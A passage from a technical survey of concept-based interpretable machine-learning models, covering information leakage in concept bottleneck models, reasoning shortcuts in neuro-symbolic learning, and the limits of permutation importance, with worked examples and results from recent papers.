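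In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used artificial data with two inputs. A model that used the true concepts was right 74.5% of the time, while one that used the concept detectors' raw outputs was right 95.9% of the time. When they squeezed the outputs into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. The concepts were the same for the raw and squeezed outputs, so how useful a concept seems depends partly on the form of its detector's output.

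Leakage gets worse if a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and set the label to 1 if at least two were positive. They gave the model concepts for the signs of the first two numbers only. The true values of these two concepts allow at most 75% accuracy, because the third number determines the label whenever the first two have different signs. Jointly trained models exceeded 90%. Adding a spare, unnamed unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't reliably learn it and the named concepts still carried information about it.

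### How to measure leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, the quantity that tree learners call information gain. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ its predicted value, Y the label, I the mutual information and H the entropy. The concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)).

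In the example with large squares, the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true concept supplies 0.31 bits, and the detector's probability supplies all 0.81, so the score is 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A companion score measures whether predicted concepts carry more information about each other than the true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

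A model can leak information even when its accuracy is high. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of three-dimensional shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the label almost perfectly. When the predicted concepts were all replaced with the true ones, one model stayed as accurate as an inference layer trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points below it. The leakage scores distinguished the two models without this replacement. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall after replacement ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older impurity score.

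The shortfall is also an imperfect standard. It is zero for the large squares because no inference layer can exceed 75% with the true concept. So Parisini and colleagues treat a poor result after replacement as proof of leakage, but don't take a good result to rule it out.

They used the scores to study what causes leakage. A larger λ reduced leakage, though not to zero, and unbounded concept scores leaked more than probabilities. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear inference layer for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9.

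Their example of a missing concept is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts cover. The model may therefore store signs of spread in the value for "tumour grade". If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

Two other papers address the same mismatch between a concept's name and the information it carries. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different information-based measure of leakage, tests it mainly on synthetic data, and finds that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a training penalty that pushes each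 part of the concept layer to keep only information about its own concept.

Leaked information may be present in a concept without having much effect on the output, so a leakage score, which measures what a concept contains, can't replace a test of whether the model relies on it. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, so a concept can hold much more leaked information. Parisini and colleagues argue that these models owe their accuracy to leakage, and cite a test in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. However, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that in an artificial task about robots, a concept embedding model encoded the shape of the robot's feet, which was missing from the concept set, but made little use of it.

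*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that most objections to leakage concern incomplete concept sets and don't specify a definition of interpretability under which leaky models are worse. It adds that leaky models can still partly explain their predictions, and can respond well to corrections if trained to do so. This is a reasonable defence when the alternative is a model with no concepts. For rules, though, we can define interpretability by a test of whether a person who knows the true concept values can work out the model's prediction. In the example with large squares, that person would get half the squares wrong.

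### What rounding costs

The simplest remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage. The values 0.6 and 0.9 then both become 1, and accuracy in the example falls to the 75% that the true concept allows. Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in any of their models with rounded concepts and separately trained stages.

How much accuracy a model loses by rounding its concepts depends on whether those concepts are sufficient for the task. With complete sets, an inference layer that received the true concepts was right almost 100% of the time on all five datasets. With incomplete sets, its accuracy was between 65.5% and 84%. On the bird dataset, for example, keeping 22 of the 112 concepts gave 83.6%. These figures are roughly the upper limit for a model that uses rounded concepts and the same inference layer. Models that used probabilities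 and a small λ were about as accurate with incomplete sets as with complete ones, because the probabilities could leak the missing information.

In 2022, Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed two ways to make rounded concepts more competitive. The first adds an unnamed channel for whatever the concepts leave out. The second predicts the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may come to rely on the extra channel and bypass the concepts.

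### Detectors that respond to the surroundings

Rounding doesn't help if the detector responds to the wrong property. In the original squares-and-circles data, a detector for "square" could use only colour and still classify 95% of the objects correctly. Its rounded output is 1 for every red object, so the rule "if square, predict 1" fails just as "if red, predict 1" does when colour is no longer correlated with shape. A reader of the rule can't see that "square" depends on colour.

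The CTL score doesn't detect this either. The true shape supplies all the information about the label, while the colour-based detector supplies only 71% of it. The difference is negative, so the score is zero. Parisini and colleagues interpret a negative difference as poor concept learning instead of leakage.

*Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns to associate "cow" with mountains because its training photographs came from Switzerland. The paper's method comes with a guarantee that it learns the right concepts, but it assumes that another method has already separated the underlying causes in the images.

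The bird data provide some evidence of this. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected each concept. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, even when the detectors had been trained separately from the label. However, such maps are not very reliable, and they suspect that existing methods for making them may not suit these models.

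Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the detectors more directly by covering parts of an image. If a detector for tail colour looks at the tail, covering the tail should change its output much more than covering another part. The table shows the average change in a concept's predicted value:

| Data and model | Named part covered | Unrelated part covered |
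|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes, ordinary concept model | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial shapes, concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Everyday photographs, ordinary concept model | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds, ordinary concept model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, model with automatically generated concepts | 0.053 | 0.052 |

For the birds, it made almost no difference which part Raman and colleagues covered. They conclude that the detectors predict a tail's colour from the head and body. The labelling probably contributes to this. As Margeloiu and colleagues note, every training image of a species in this dataset has the same concept labels, so anything that identifies the species, such as the shape of the head, also predicts the tail colour.

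Raman and colleagues also used a program to find the pixel values outside the relevant part that would change the prediction the most. The images contained separate shapes whose types were independent, so there was no correlation between them for the detectors to use. Even so, the program could change a concept's value by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

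The test with chosen pixels is weaker evidence that detectors use context, because the seven-layer model in the first row of the table was fully vulnerable to such pixels, yet covering an unrelated shape hardly affected it. Raman and colleagues suggest that concept embedding models may help, because they did better on the test with chosen pixels. But in the second row, covering the unrelated shape affected these models almost as much as covering the named one, which suggests the opposite.

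More varied training data did help. Raman and colleagues compared images with the same true value for a concept and recorded the largest difference in its predicted value. When the training data contained at least half of the available concept combinations, this difference fell to 0.06 for the artificial shapes and 0.14 for the birds and the photographs. A detector can't rely on the head to identify the tail colour if the same head occurs with many different tails.

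### When meaningless concepts work

A model's accuracy is poor evidence that its concepts mean what their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with concepts that have no meaning at all. They drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and called each image "true" or "false" according to the side it fell on. They then predicted whether the digit was odd or even, using images of 0, 1, 6 and 7 only:

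| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

A network that used the pixels directly reached 99% accuracy. With 100 concepts, rounding lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points, but predictions from the rounded concepts are still far better than guessing. Each yes-or-no value carries little information, but ten of them can form 1,024 patterns.

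Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, explain mathematically why random concepts work so well in a common design. An existing network turns each image into a list z of d numbers, and each of k concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers. The inference layer is linear. Suppose the weights for the concepts are random and someone wants to reproduce a classifier that uses z directly, with the score w·z + b. The expected squared error of the best reproduction is at most

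σ²‖w‖²(1 − k/d) for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

where σ² is the variance of z in its most variable direction. With d random concepts, the inference layer can recover z exactly, just as one can solve d independent equations for d unknowns. A model with 512 numbers per image and 512 random concepts therefore loses nothing.

Experiments in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) are consistent with this. The paper compared learned concepts with random ones on three image datasets, including the birds. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy approached that of a model without a concept layer. Learned concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones.

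Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models by their number of effective concepts, the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. With five random concepts and d = 512, the bound on the error is only 1% lower than with none, so random concepts lose their advantage. Their own model, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to find the concepts in the training images. With five effective concepts per class, it was 4 to 51 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on five benchmarks.

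A model with few concepts can still have the wrong ones. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all of VLG-CBM's concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza", and the model still made correct predictions from only one or two concepts. This is possible because VLG-CBM uses an object detector to check each training image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. If "bird pizza" is listed for one species, the detector can mark it as present only in pictures of that species. A concept trained on these labels can then recognise the species, whatever the concept is called. Limiting the number of concepts doesn't prevent this, because a single concept can be enough to identify the class.

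A model can use fewer concepts without losing much accuracy. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), accuracy was reasonable with 50 concepts and almost stopped improving at 300. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports that its models matched the accuracy of a network without concepts on six image datasets, using far fewer concepts than most of the methods it was compared with. On one set of skin images, a competing method came closer to that network's accuracy but needed about ten times as many concepts. These methods obtain their concepts without human labels, so high accuracy with few concepts doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly.

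### Inside a neural rule learner

Replacing the linear inference layer with rules might also reduce leakage. The concept reasoner of Barbiero and colleagues, which produced the banana rule in the first section, writes a new rule for each input. Suppose its concepts are "square", "red" and "large", and the input is a small red square. It computes its score for class 1 as follows:

1. A network turns the image into one vector per concept and calculates a truth value from each vector. Here the values are 0.9 for "square", 0.95 for "red" and 0.2 for "large".
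2. The role network, which decides on negation, chooses "square", "red" and "not large", with values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8.
3. The relevance network keeps "square" and "red" and drops "not large", whose value becomes 1.
4. Fuzzy logic combines the values. If "and" takes the smallest one, the result is 0.9.
5. This is above 0.5, so the model predicts 1 and gives the rule "if square and red, predict 1".

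"Red" enters the rule in the third step. The relevance network learns from the training labels, so it keeps any concept that helps predict them, even if the concept has no causal role.

Rules can reduce leakage for two reasons. First, they can express combinations that a linear layer can't, which removes one of the causes that Parisini and colleagues identified. The size of this benefit is uncertain because Parisini and colleagues tested only linear layers. Using rules need not reduce accuracy, since the logic gates of Vemuri and colleagues did better than a linear layer on the bird data. Second, rules may have a fixed cut-off. A linear layer can learn to separate 0.6 from 0.9, but the rule "if square, predict 1" with a cut-off of 0.5 gives the same prediction for both.

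This protection can fail if "and" multiplies the values instead of taking the smallest. Suppose the model also has the concept "right angles", which is true of every square and no circle. Its detector, like the one for "square", gives 0.9 for large squares and 0.6 for small ones. The rule "if square and right angles, predict 1" then gives 0.81 for large squares and 0.36 for small ones, so only the large ones pass. In ordinary logic, "right angles" is redundant in this rule, but here it allows the model to classify squares by size.

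The vectors create another opening. The role and relevance networks use the whole vector for a concept, which can contain more than its truth value. In an invented case, the vector for "square" also encodes colour, and the relevance network keeps only "square":

| Object | Truth value of "square" | Rule for class 1 | Value of the rule | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | 0.9 | square | 0.9 | 1 |
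| red circle | 0.1 | not square | 0.9 | 1 |
| blue square | 0.9 | not square | 0.1 | 0 |
| blue circle | 0.1 | square | 0.1 | 0 |

Every prediction follows colour, but colour appears in none of the rules. Rounding the truth values wouldn't change this, because the role network would still have the vectors. Someone who checked only the red square would find the sensible rule "if square, predict 1". Comparing the rules for many objects reveals the problem, because the model uses both "square" and "not square" as reasons for the same class. A model that applies the same rules to every input can't switch rules in this way.

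## When concepts and rules are learned together

In the last example of the previous section, switching rules from one object to the next concealed the model's use of colour. A model that applies the same rules to every object can also have concepts that don't mean what their names suggest. This is most likely when the model learns from the final labels alone, as many do because concept labels are expensive. Different sets of concepts can lead to the same final labels.

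### When the rules are given

Neuro-symbolic models combine a neural network that detects concepts with logical rules, which people often write in advance. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, otherwise go". The training images are labeled "stop" or "go", but the pedestrians and red lights in them are not labeled. A network that outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians makes no errors on these labels, because the car must stop in both cases. This is called a reasoning shortcut, where the model follows the rules and predicts the right labels, but its concepts have the wrong meaning.

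An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the mistake, which becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose an ambulance uses the same network with an extra rule that lets it pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on.

In another example, a network is given a handwritten 4 and 5 with the label 9, a handwritten 3 and 2 with the label 5, and the rule that the label is the sum of the two digits. Reading every digit correctly fits both examples, but so does reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Six ordered pairs of digits add up to 5 and ten add up to 9, so 60 readings fit the data, and only one is correct. Adding an example of two 2s with the label 4 would fix the reading of 2, and therefore of 3, leaving ten possible readings.

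According to Marconato and colleagues, four things determine whether such shortcuts exist: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the training objective. Changing only how a model reasons with its rules doesn't remove the shortcuts.

### Symmetries in the rules

The driving rule treats pedestrians and red lights identically, so swapping them doesn't change its output. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) trace shortcuts to such symmetries in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They treat the problem as one of assigning a different concept to each of the network's outputs, with the rules as constraints. If more than one assignment satisfies the rules, every one except the intended one is a shortcut.

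In their first example, four outputs stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and fourth to add up to 3, and likewise the second and third. The first output can be any of the four digits, which determines the fourth. The second can then be either of the two remaining digits, which determines the third. This gives eight solutions, seven of which are shortcuts. Fixing the second output at its correct value leaves two solutions, and fixing the first as well leaves one.

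An obvious check for shortcuts is to swap two concepts and see whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that if a set of rules has no shortcuts, every swap breaks a rule, but that shortcuts can exist even when every swap does. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but moving all three one step along preserves every rule, so the outputs can be 0, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1.

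Deciding whether a set of rules has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to verify, but every known method for proving that none exists can take exponential time in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is generally thought to be harder. Finding the smallest set of candidate fixed values that removes all the shortcuts is NP-hard.

These are worst cases. On eight benchmark tasks, the search took less than a second, but it stopped after 10,000 solutions. Both driving tasks reached that limit even when each output had to stand for a different concept.

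Takemura and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts. Their program repeatedly finds a shortcut and fixes the meaning of one output that the shortcut gets wrong. This worked for six of the eight tasks, but on one of the driving tasks the program had to fix all 21 outputs. The rules were then no help in identifying the concepts, because a person would have to supply the meaning of every output. The program used only two to eight invented examples for the driving tasks and two other tasks, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

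This analysis requires explicit rules, and its main theorems cover only shortcuts that give each output a different concept. They don't cover a network that merges several concepts into one or a model that learns its rules from the data.

### Two maps

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the idea to models that learn both concepts and rules. Let t be the list of an object's true concept values, such as "square, large". They describe the model by two maps:

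- α takes the true values t to the learned concept values c.
- β takes the learned values c to a label.

The map α summarises the concept detector, averaged over all inputs with the same true values, and β is the inference layer. Let β* be the correct rule, which takes the true values to the label. The model fits the training labels perfectly if

β(α(t)) = β*(t) for every t that occurs in the training data.

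This condition applies only to the two maps in combination, so an error in β can compensate for an error in α.

A model has the intended semantics if each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, and the inference layer applies the correct rule to them. The order of the concepts and the names of their values don't matter. Formally, there must be a reordering P of the concepts and a relabelling ψ of each concept's values, which merges none of them, such that

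α(t) = ψ(P(t)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

For example, a model may learn a concept that is 1 for circles and 0 for squares, together with the rule "if the concept is 0, predict square". This model has the intended semantics because a person can name the concept "circle" and then read the rule correctly.

A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair of maps that fits the training labels perfectly without having the intended semantics. The concepts, the rule, or both may be wrong. In the driving example, only the concepts are wrong. The rule alone can be wrong if every square in the training data is red and no circle is, because a model with perfect detectors for shape and color can then learn "if red, predict 1", as in the earlier section on correlated inputs.

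### Odd and even digits

Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate the third case with a task in which the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The true concepts are the digits. The training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one.

A model can fit these data by reducing each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and then subtracting the second value from the first:

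| First digit | Second digit | Learned concepts | Difference | Correct label | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| odd | odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| odd | even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| even | odd | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | no |

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, the model is right on the 75 in the training data and wrong on the other 25. An inference layer that can output only 0 or 1 could learn the rule "if the first digit is odd and the second is even, predict 1", which fails on the same 25 pairs.

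The subtraction, not the reduction to odd and even, causes these errors. With the rule "predict 1 if the two values differ", the reduced concepts would give the right label for all 100 pairs. But they would be useless for adding the digits, and someone who took them to be digits would misread the model.

Whether the reduction is a fault depends on which concepts the designer intended. If the designer intended only "odd" and "even", the reduction would be correct. Bortolotti and colleagues note that a finer set of true concepts can allow more shortcuts than a coarser one.

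### An irrelevant factor that cancels

Adding the missing pairs to the training data would rule out the subtraction, but some joint shortcuts remain possible even when the data contain every combination. For example, suppose the objects are squares or circles and large or small, in all four combinations. The variable g is 1 for squares and 0 for circles, and z is 1 for large objects and 0 for small ones. The label is g, so z is causally irrelevant.

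Suppose the model learns two concepts, "g xor z" and "z", and predicts 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

| Object | g | z | First concept (g xor z) | Second concept (z) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| small square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| large circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| small circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factor z enters twice and cancels, because (g xor z) xor z = g. The prediction is right for every object, and therefore for any mixture of objects. No accuracy test can reveal that the model uses size, even if the test data come from a very different source.

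The model's rules are "if the first concept is 1 and the object is small, predict 1" and "if the first concept is 0 and the object is large, predict 1". The logical tests for redundancy wouldn't flag the size condition in either rule, because deleting it would change predictions. The statistical tests wouldn't flag it either. If half of the squares and half of the circles are large, neither concept predicts the label alone, but together they determine it.

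Whether size affects the model's output depends on how size is changed. Enlarging a small square changes both concepts, and the prediction stays at 1. Changing only the second concept inside the model flips the prediction. Anyone testing the model by altering inputs therefore has to specify which change they make. A person who overwrites the size value by hand makes the second kind of change and may turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

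The table assumes that the detectors never make mistakes. If each is wrong on 5% of objects, independently of the other, the model's predictions are wrong on 9.5%. A model that used only a shape detector with the same error rate would be wrong on 5%. But the lower accuracy would not show that size was the cause.

### Counting the shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues give a formula for the number of joint shortcuts. It covers deterministic maps, those in which α always gives the same concept values for the same true values and β gives a single label:

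number of shortcuts = Σ 1[β(α(t)) = β*(t) for every t in the training data] − C.

The sum runs over all pairs of maps α and β. The bracket is 1 for a pair that fits all the training labels and 0 otherwise. C, the number of pairs with the intended semantics, equals the number of ways to relabel the values of each concept, multiplied by the number of ways to reorder concepts that have the same number of values.

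For the shapes above, α assigns one of four combinations of concept values to each of four kinds of object, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. β assigns one of two labels to each of the four combinations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 maps. Of the 4,096 pairs of maps, 168 fit all the labels. Eight of these have the intended semantics, because each concept can keep its values or have them swapped, and the two concepts can come in either order. The other 160 are shortcuts, including the one that cancels.

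The same calculation shows how much different kinds of information would help:

| What training provides | Pairs of maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| labels for large squares and small circles only | 768 | 760 |
| labels for all four kinds of object | 168 | 160 |
| the same, and different kinds must get different concept values | 24 | 16 |
| labels for all four kinds, and the correct rule | 16 | 15 |
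| labels for all four kinds, and all true concept values | 1 | 0 |

The cancelling factor is among the 16 shortcuts in the third row because it gives each kind of object its own concept values. Providing the correct rule excludes it. The other 15 affect only the size concept, which the correct rule doesn't use.

Bortolotti and colleagues applied the formula to the task with odd and even sums, using all pairs of digits but fewer than ten different digits. The larger counts are approximate:

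| Number of digits | Shortcuts with the rule given | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused parts of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 5 | 370 | 116 million | 1,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

Learning the rules looks far worse in the third column than in the fourth. With three digits, a model that reduces each digit to odd or even uses only two of its three concept values. Its inference layer is a table with nine entries, five of which never affect a prediction. These five can be filled in 32 ways, and the formula counts each way as a separate shortcut. Without this repetition, learning the rules adds one shortcut with three digits and multiplies the number of shortcuts by about 16 with eight digits.

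The unused entries can still matter to a reader of the inference layer, who may not know which parts the model uses. They could also affect predictions if new inputs produced concept values that had not occurred before.

### When no shortcuts remain

If the formula gives zero, Bortolotti and colleagues prove that there are no joint shortcuts at all, including those in which the maps are not deterministic. Every model that fits the labels as well as possible then has the intended semantics. The proof needs three assumptions:

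1. The true concept values can be recovered from the input.
2. The true concept values determine the label.
3. When two sets of concept values lead to different labels, the inference layer is less certain about any blend of the two than about the more certain one.

Inference layers based on probabilistic logic satisfy the third assumption. A linear layer is not guaranteed to, but when Bortolotti and colleagues trained one to add digits, it satisfied the assumption for 95% of the pairs of concept values they checked, and the violations were tiny.

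A more important limitation is that a linear layer never assigns a probability of exactly 1, so it can approach a perfect fit but never reach it, and the theorem applies only approximately. A steep linear layer that separates the values 0.6 and 0.9, as in the earlier example of leakage, can satisfy the third assumption.

The first assumption fails whenever an image is blurred or hides the relevant part of an object. If that is why the shape detector makes mistakes on the original squares-and-circles data, no detector can do better, and fitting the labels as well as possible favours the colour rule.

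The second assumption fails if a concept is missing, as in the biopsy example of Parisini and colleagues. It also fails if two doctors give the same knee different grades, or if one pneumonia patient dies and another with the same recorded features survives. According to work by Marconato and others, cited by Bortolotti and colleagues, it may be impossible to deal with reasoning shortcuts without this assumption.

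The theory also assumes that the model has the same number of concepts as the true set, with the same number of values for each. A designer who doesn't know the true concepts can't ensure this or evaluate the formula.

These assumptions make the guarantee that a task has no shortcuts harder to apply, because many real tasks violate at least one of them. They limit the warning about shortcuts less. Shortcuts can exist even in perfect data, so better labels and more examples of the same kind can't be relied on to determine a concept's meaning, and noise will rarely make this easier.

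### What models learn in practice

Bortolotti and colleagues tested models on four tasks. Two use pairs of handwritten digits, and the model predicts their sum in one and whether the sum is odd in the other. The third uses computer-generated scenes with two to four objects, and a logical formula assigns each scene to one of three classes. The fourth uses dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts, from which the model predicts whether a car should go forward, stop or turn. None of the models had concept labels in this test.

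The table shows three of the models. DeepProbLog is given the correct rules and learns only the concepts. The concept bottleneck model and Deep Symbolic Learning learn both, and Deep Symbolic Learning represents its rules as a truth table. All scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Inference layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
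| Sum of digits | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given |
| Sum of digits | Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sum of digits | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Odd or even sum | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | given |
| Odd or even sum | Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Odd or even sum | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Generated scenes | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | given |
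| Generated scenes | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.44 | given |
| Driving | Concept bottleneck | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Bortolotti and colleagues scored the concepts after matching the learned values to the true ones as well as possible, so that a model wasn't penalised for swapping names. They scored the inference layer by giving it the true concepts, translated by the same matching, and checking its predictions.

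Predicting the sum of the digits has no shortcuts if the model processes each digit separately, and these models learned both the concepts and the rule. When the label was only whether the sum was odd, they still predicted most labels correctly, but their concepts were poor and their inference layers did about as well as guessing. Deep Symbolic Learning used about two of its ten concept values, as expected of a model that reduces each digit to odd or even. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to a bias of neural networks towards simple solutions. DeepProbLog merged many digits even though it had the correct rule.

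The driving results are weaker evidence. A joint shortcut must fit the labels perfectly, but these models had label scores of only 0.62 and 0.69. Their concepts may be poor because the models hadn't learned the task well, rather than because of shortcuts.

Almost perfect label predictions don't guarantee good concepts, even on a task without shortcuts. The concept bottleneck model in the table was trained with a small extra term that encourages it to use all of its concept values. Without that term, it predicted the sum of the digits just as well, with a label score of 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its inference layer's score to 0.37. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only models with the best possible fit.

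### Which remedies failed

Bortolotti and colleagues also trained the concept bottleneck model on the data without even-odd pairs and tested it on those pairs. They varied two kinds of extra labels. Concept labels give the model the true digits in the images. Rule labels train the inference layer directly by giving it the true digits and the correct answer.

| Concept labels | Rule labels | Label score on the kinds of pair in training | Label score on even-odd pairs |
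|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | all | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| all | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without concept labels, the model failed on almost every missing pair, just as the subtraction rule would. Rule labels alone made no difference, because an inference layer that handles true digits correctly doesn't help if the detector outputs something else. The model predicted well only when it had both kinds of label. Even then, the inference layer scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs when given the true digits, and results varied widely between runs.

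In further tests on the odd-or-even task with all pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues tried three methods that need no additional labels:

- **Reconstruction** requires the model to rebuild the image from its concepts, so that it can't discard the difference between a 3 and a 7.
- **Entropy maximisation** rewards the model for using all of its concept values about equally often.
- **Contrastive training** rewards it for giving similar concept values to altered copies of an image, such as cropped or blurred ones, and different values to other images.

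None of the three improved the quality of the concepts or the inference layer, alone or combined. Contrastive training stopped the model from using only a few concept values, but a model can use all ten and still confuse the digits, for example by sorting odd digits by their handwriting. Rule labels didn't help here either, probably because this task has shortcuts even when the model knows the correct rule. More concept labels improved every measure.

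In theory, reconstruction should prevent a model from merging digits, so its failure is surprising. A likely explanation is that the model also has unnamed variables for handwriting style, which reconstruction needs, and nothing restricts them to style. They could encode the digit's identity while the named concepts encode only whether the digit is odd.

All the models processed each digit or object separately. This prevents a concept for one digit from containing information about the other, but not the cancelling factor in the example with shapes, because shape and size belong to the same object.

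Bortolotti and colleagues also analyse mathematically the option of training on several tasks that share concepts. In the driving example, also training the car on emergencies would separate pedestrians from red lights, because the correct action would then depend on which is present. The difficulty is finding enough tasks that use the same concepts in different ways. Bortolotti and colleagues also mention a proof by Navita Goyal and colleagues that a variant of the concept bottleneck model, with a penalty that favours sparse solutions, can recover the intended concepts.

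Concept labels were the most useful remedy in these experiments, but they determine only what the concepts mean. If the training data contain only large squares and small circles, a model with perfect detectors for "square" and "large" can still learn to predict 1 if the object is square, if it is large, if it is both, or if it is either. All four rules fit every label. To choose among them, the learner needs both a small square and a large circle, or someone who knows that size doesn't matter.

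## Detecting spurious conditions from data already collected

The tests in this section need only a finished model and labelled data. They look for spurious conditions by comparing or recombining recorded values, without collecting or editing any examples. Most of the illustrations use the original squares-and-circles data, where 95% of squares and 5% of circles are red and the shape detector is wrong on 10% of objects. The model being tested is the rule "if red, predict 1", which is right 95% of the time.

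### Shuffling one input

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a model relies on an input. The tester shuffles that input's values across the examples, leaves everything else as it was, and records how much the average error rises:

importance of Xⱼ = average of L(y, f(x with xⱼ shuffled)) − average of L(y, f(x)).

Here f is the model and L is the loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Shuffling colour lowers the rule's accuracy from 95% to 50%, so colour has an importance of 0.45. The detector's output has an importance of zero, because the rule doesn't use it. These scores correctly show which inputs the rule relies on, but not that colour is a proxy. Shape would have a similar importance, 0.50, in the rule "if square, predict 1" with a perfect detector.

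The scores are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, because shuffling then creates cases that never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

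Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on artificial data with ten inputs. Five of these had equal effects on the target, and two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a 20% larger effect. In linear models, it ranked the inputs correctly. The problem therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model.

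In a smaller example, the target was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ had no effect on the target but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. A random forest predicted the target well where it had data. But almost no examples had a high x₁ and a low x₂, so the trees based their predictions for such cases on distant examples, and the output changed with x₂. Shuffling x₂ moves many examples into this sparse region, which makes x₂ look important.

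*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows for a regression model that the score of an irrelevant but correlated input doesn't go to zero as the test data grow, so the method keeps producing false positives even with a large test set.

### Why two copies can both look unimportant

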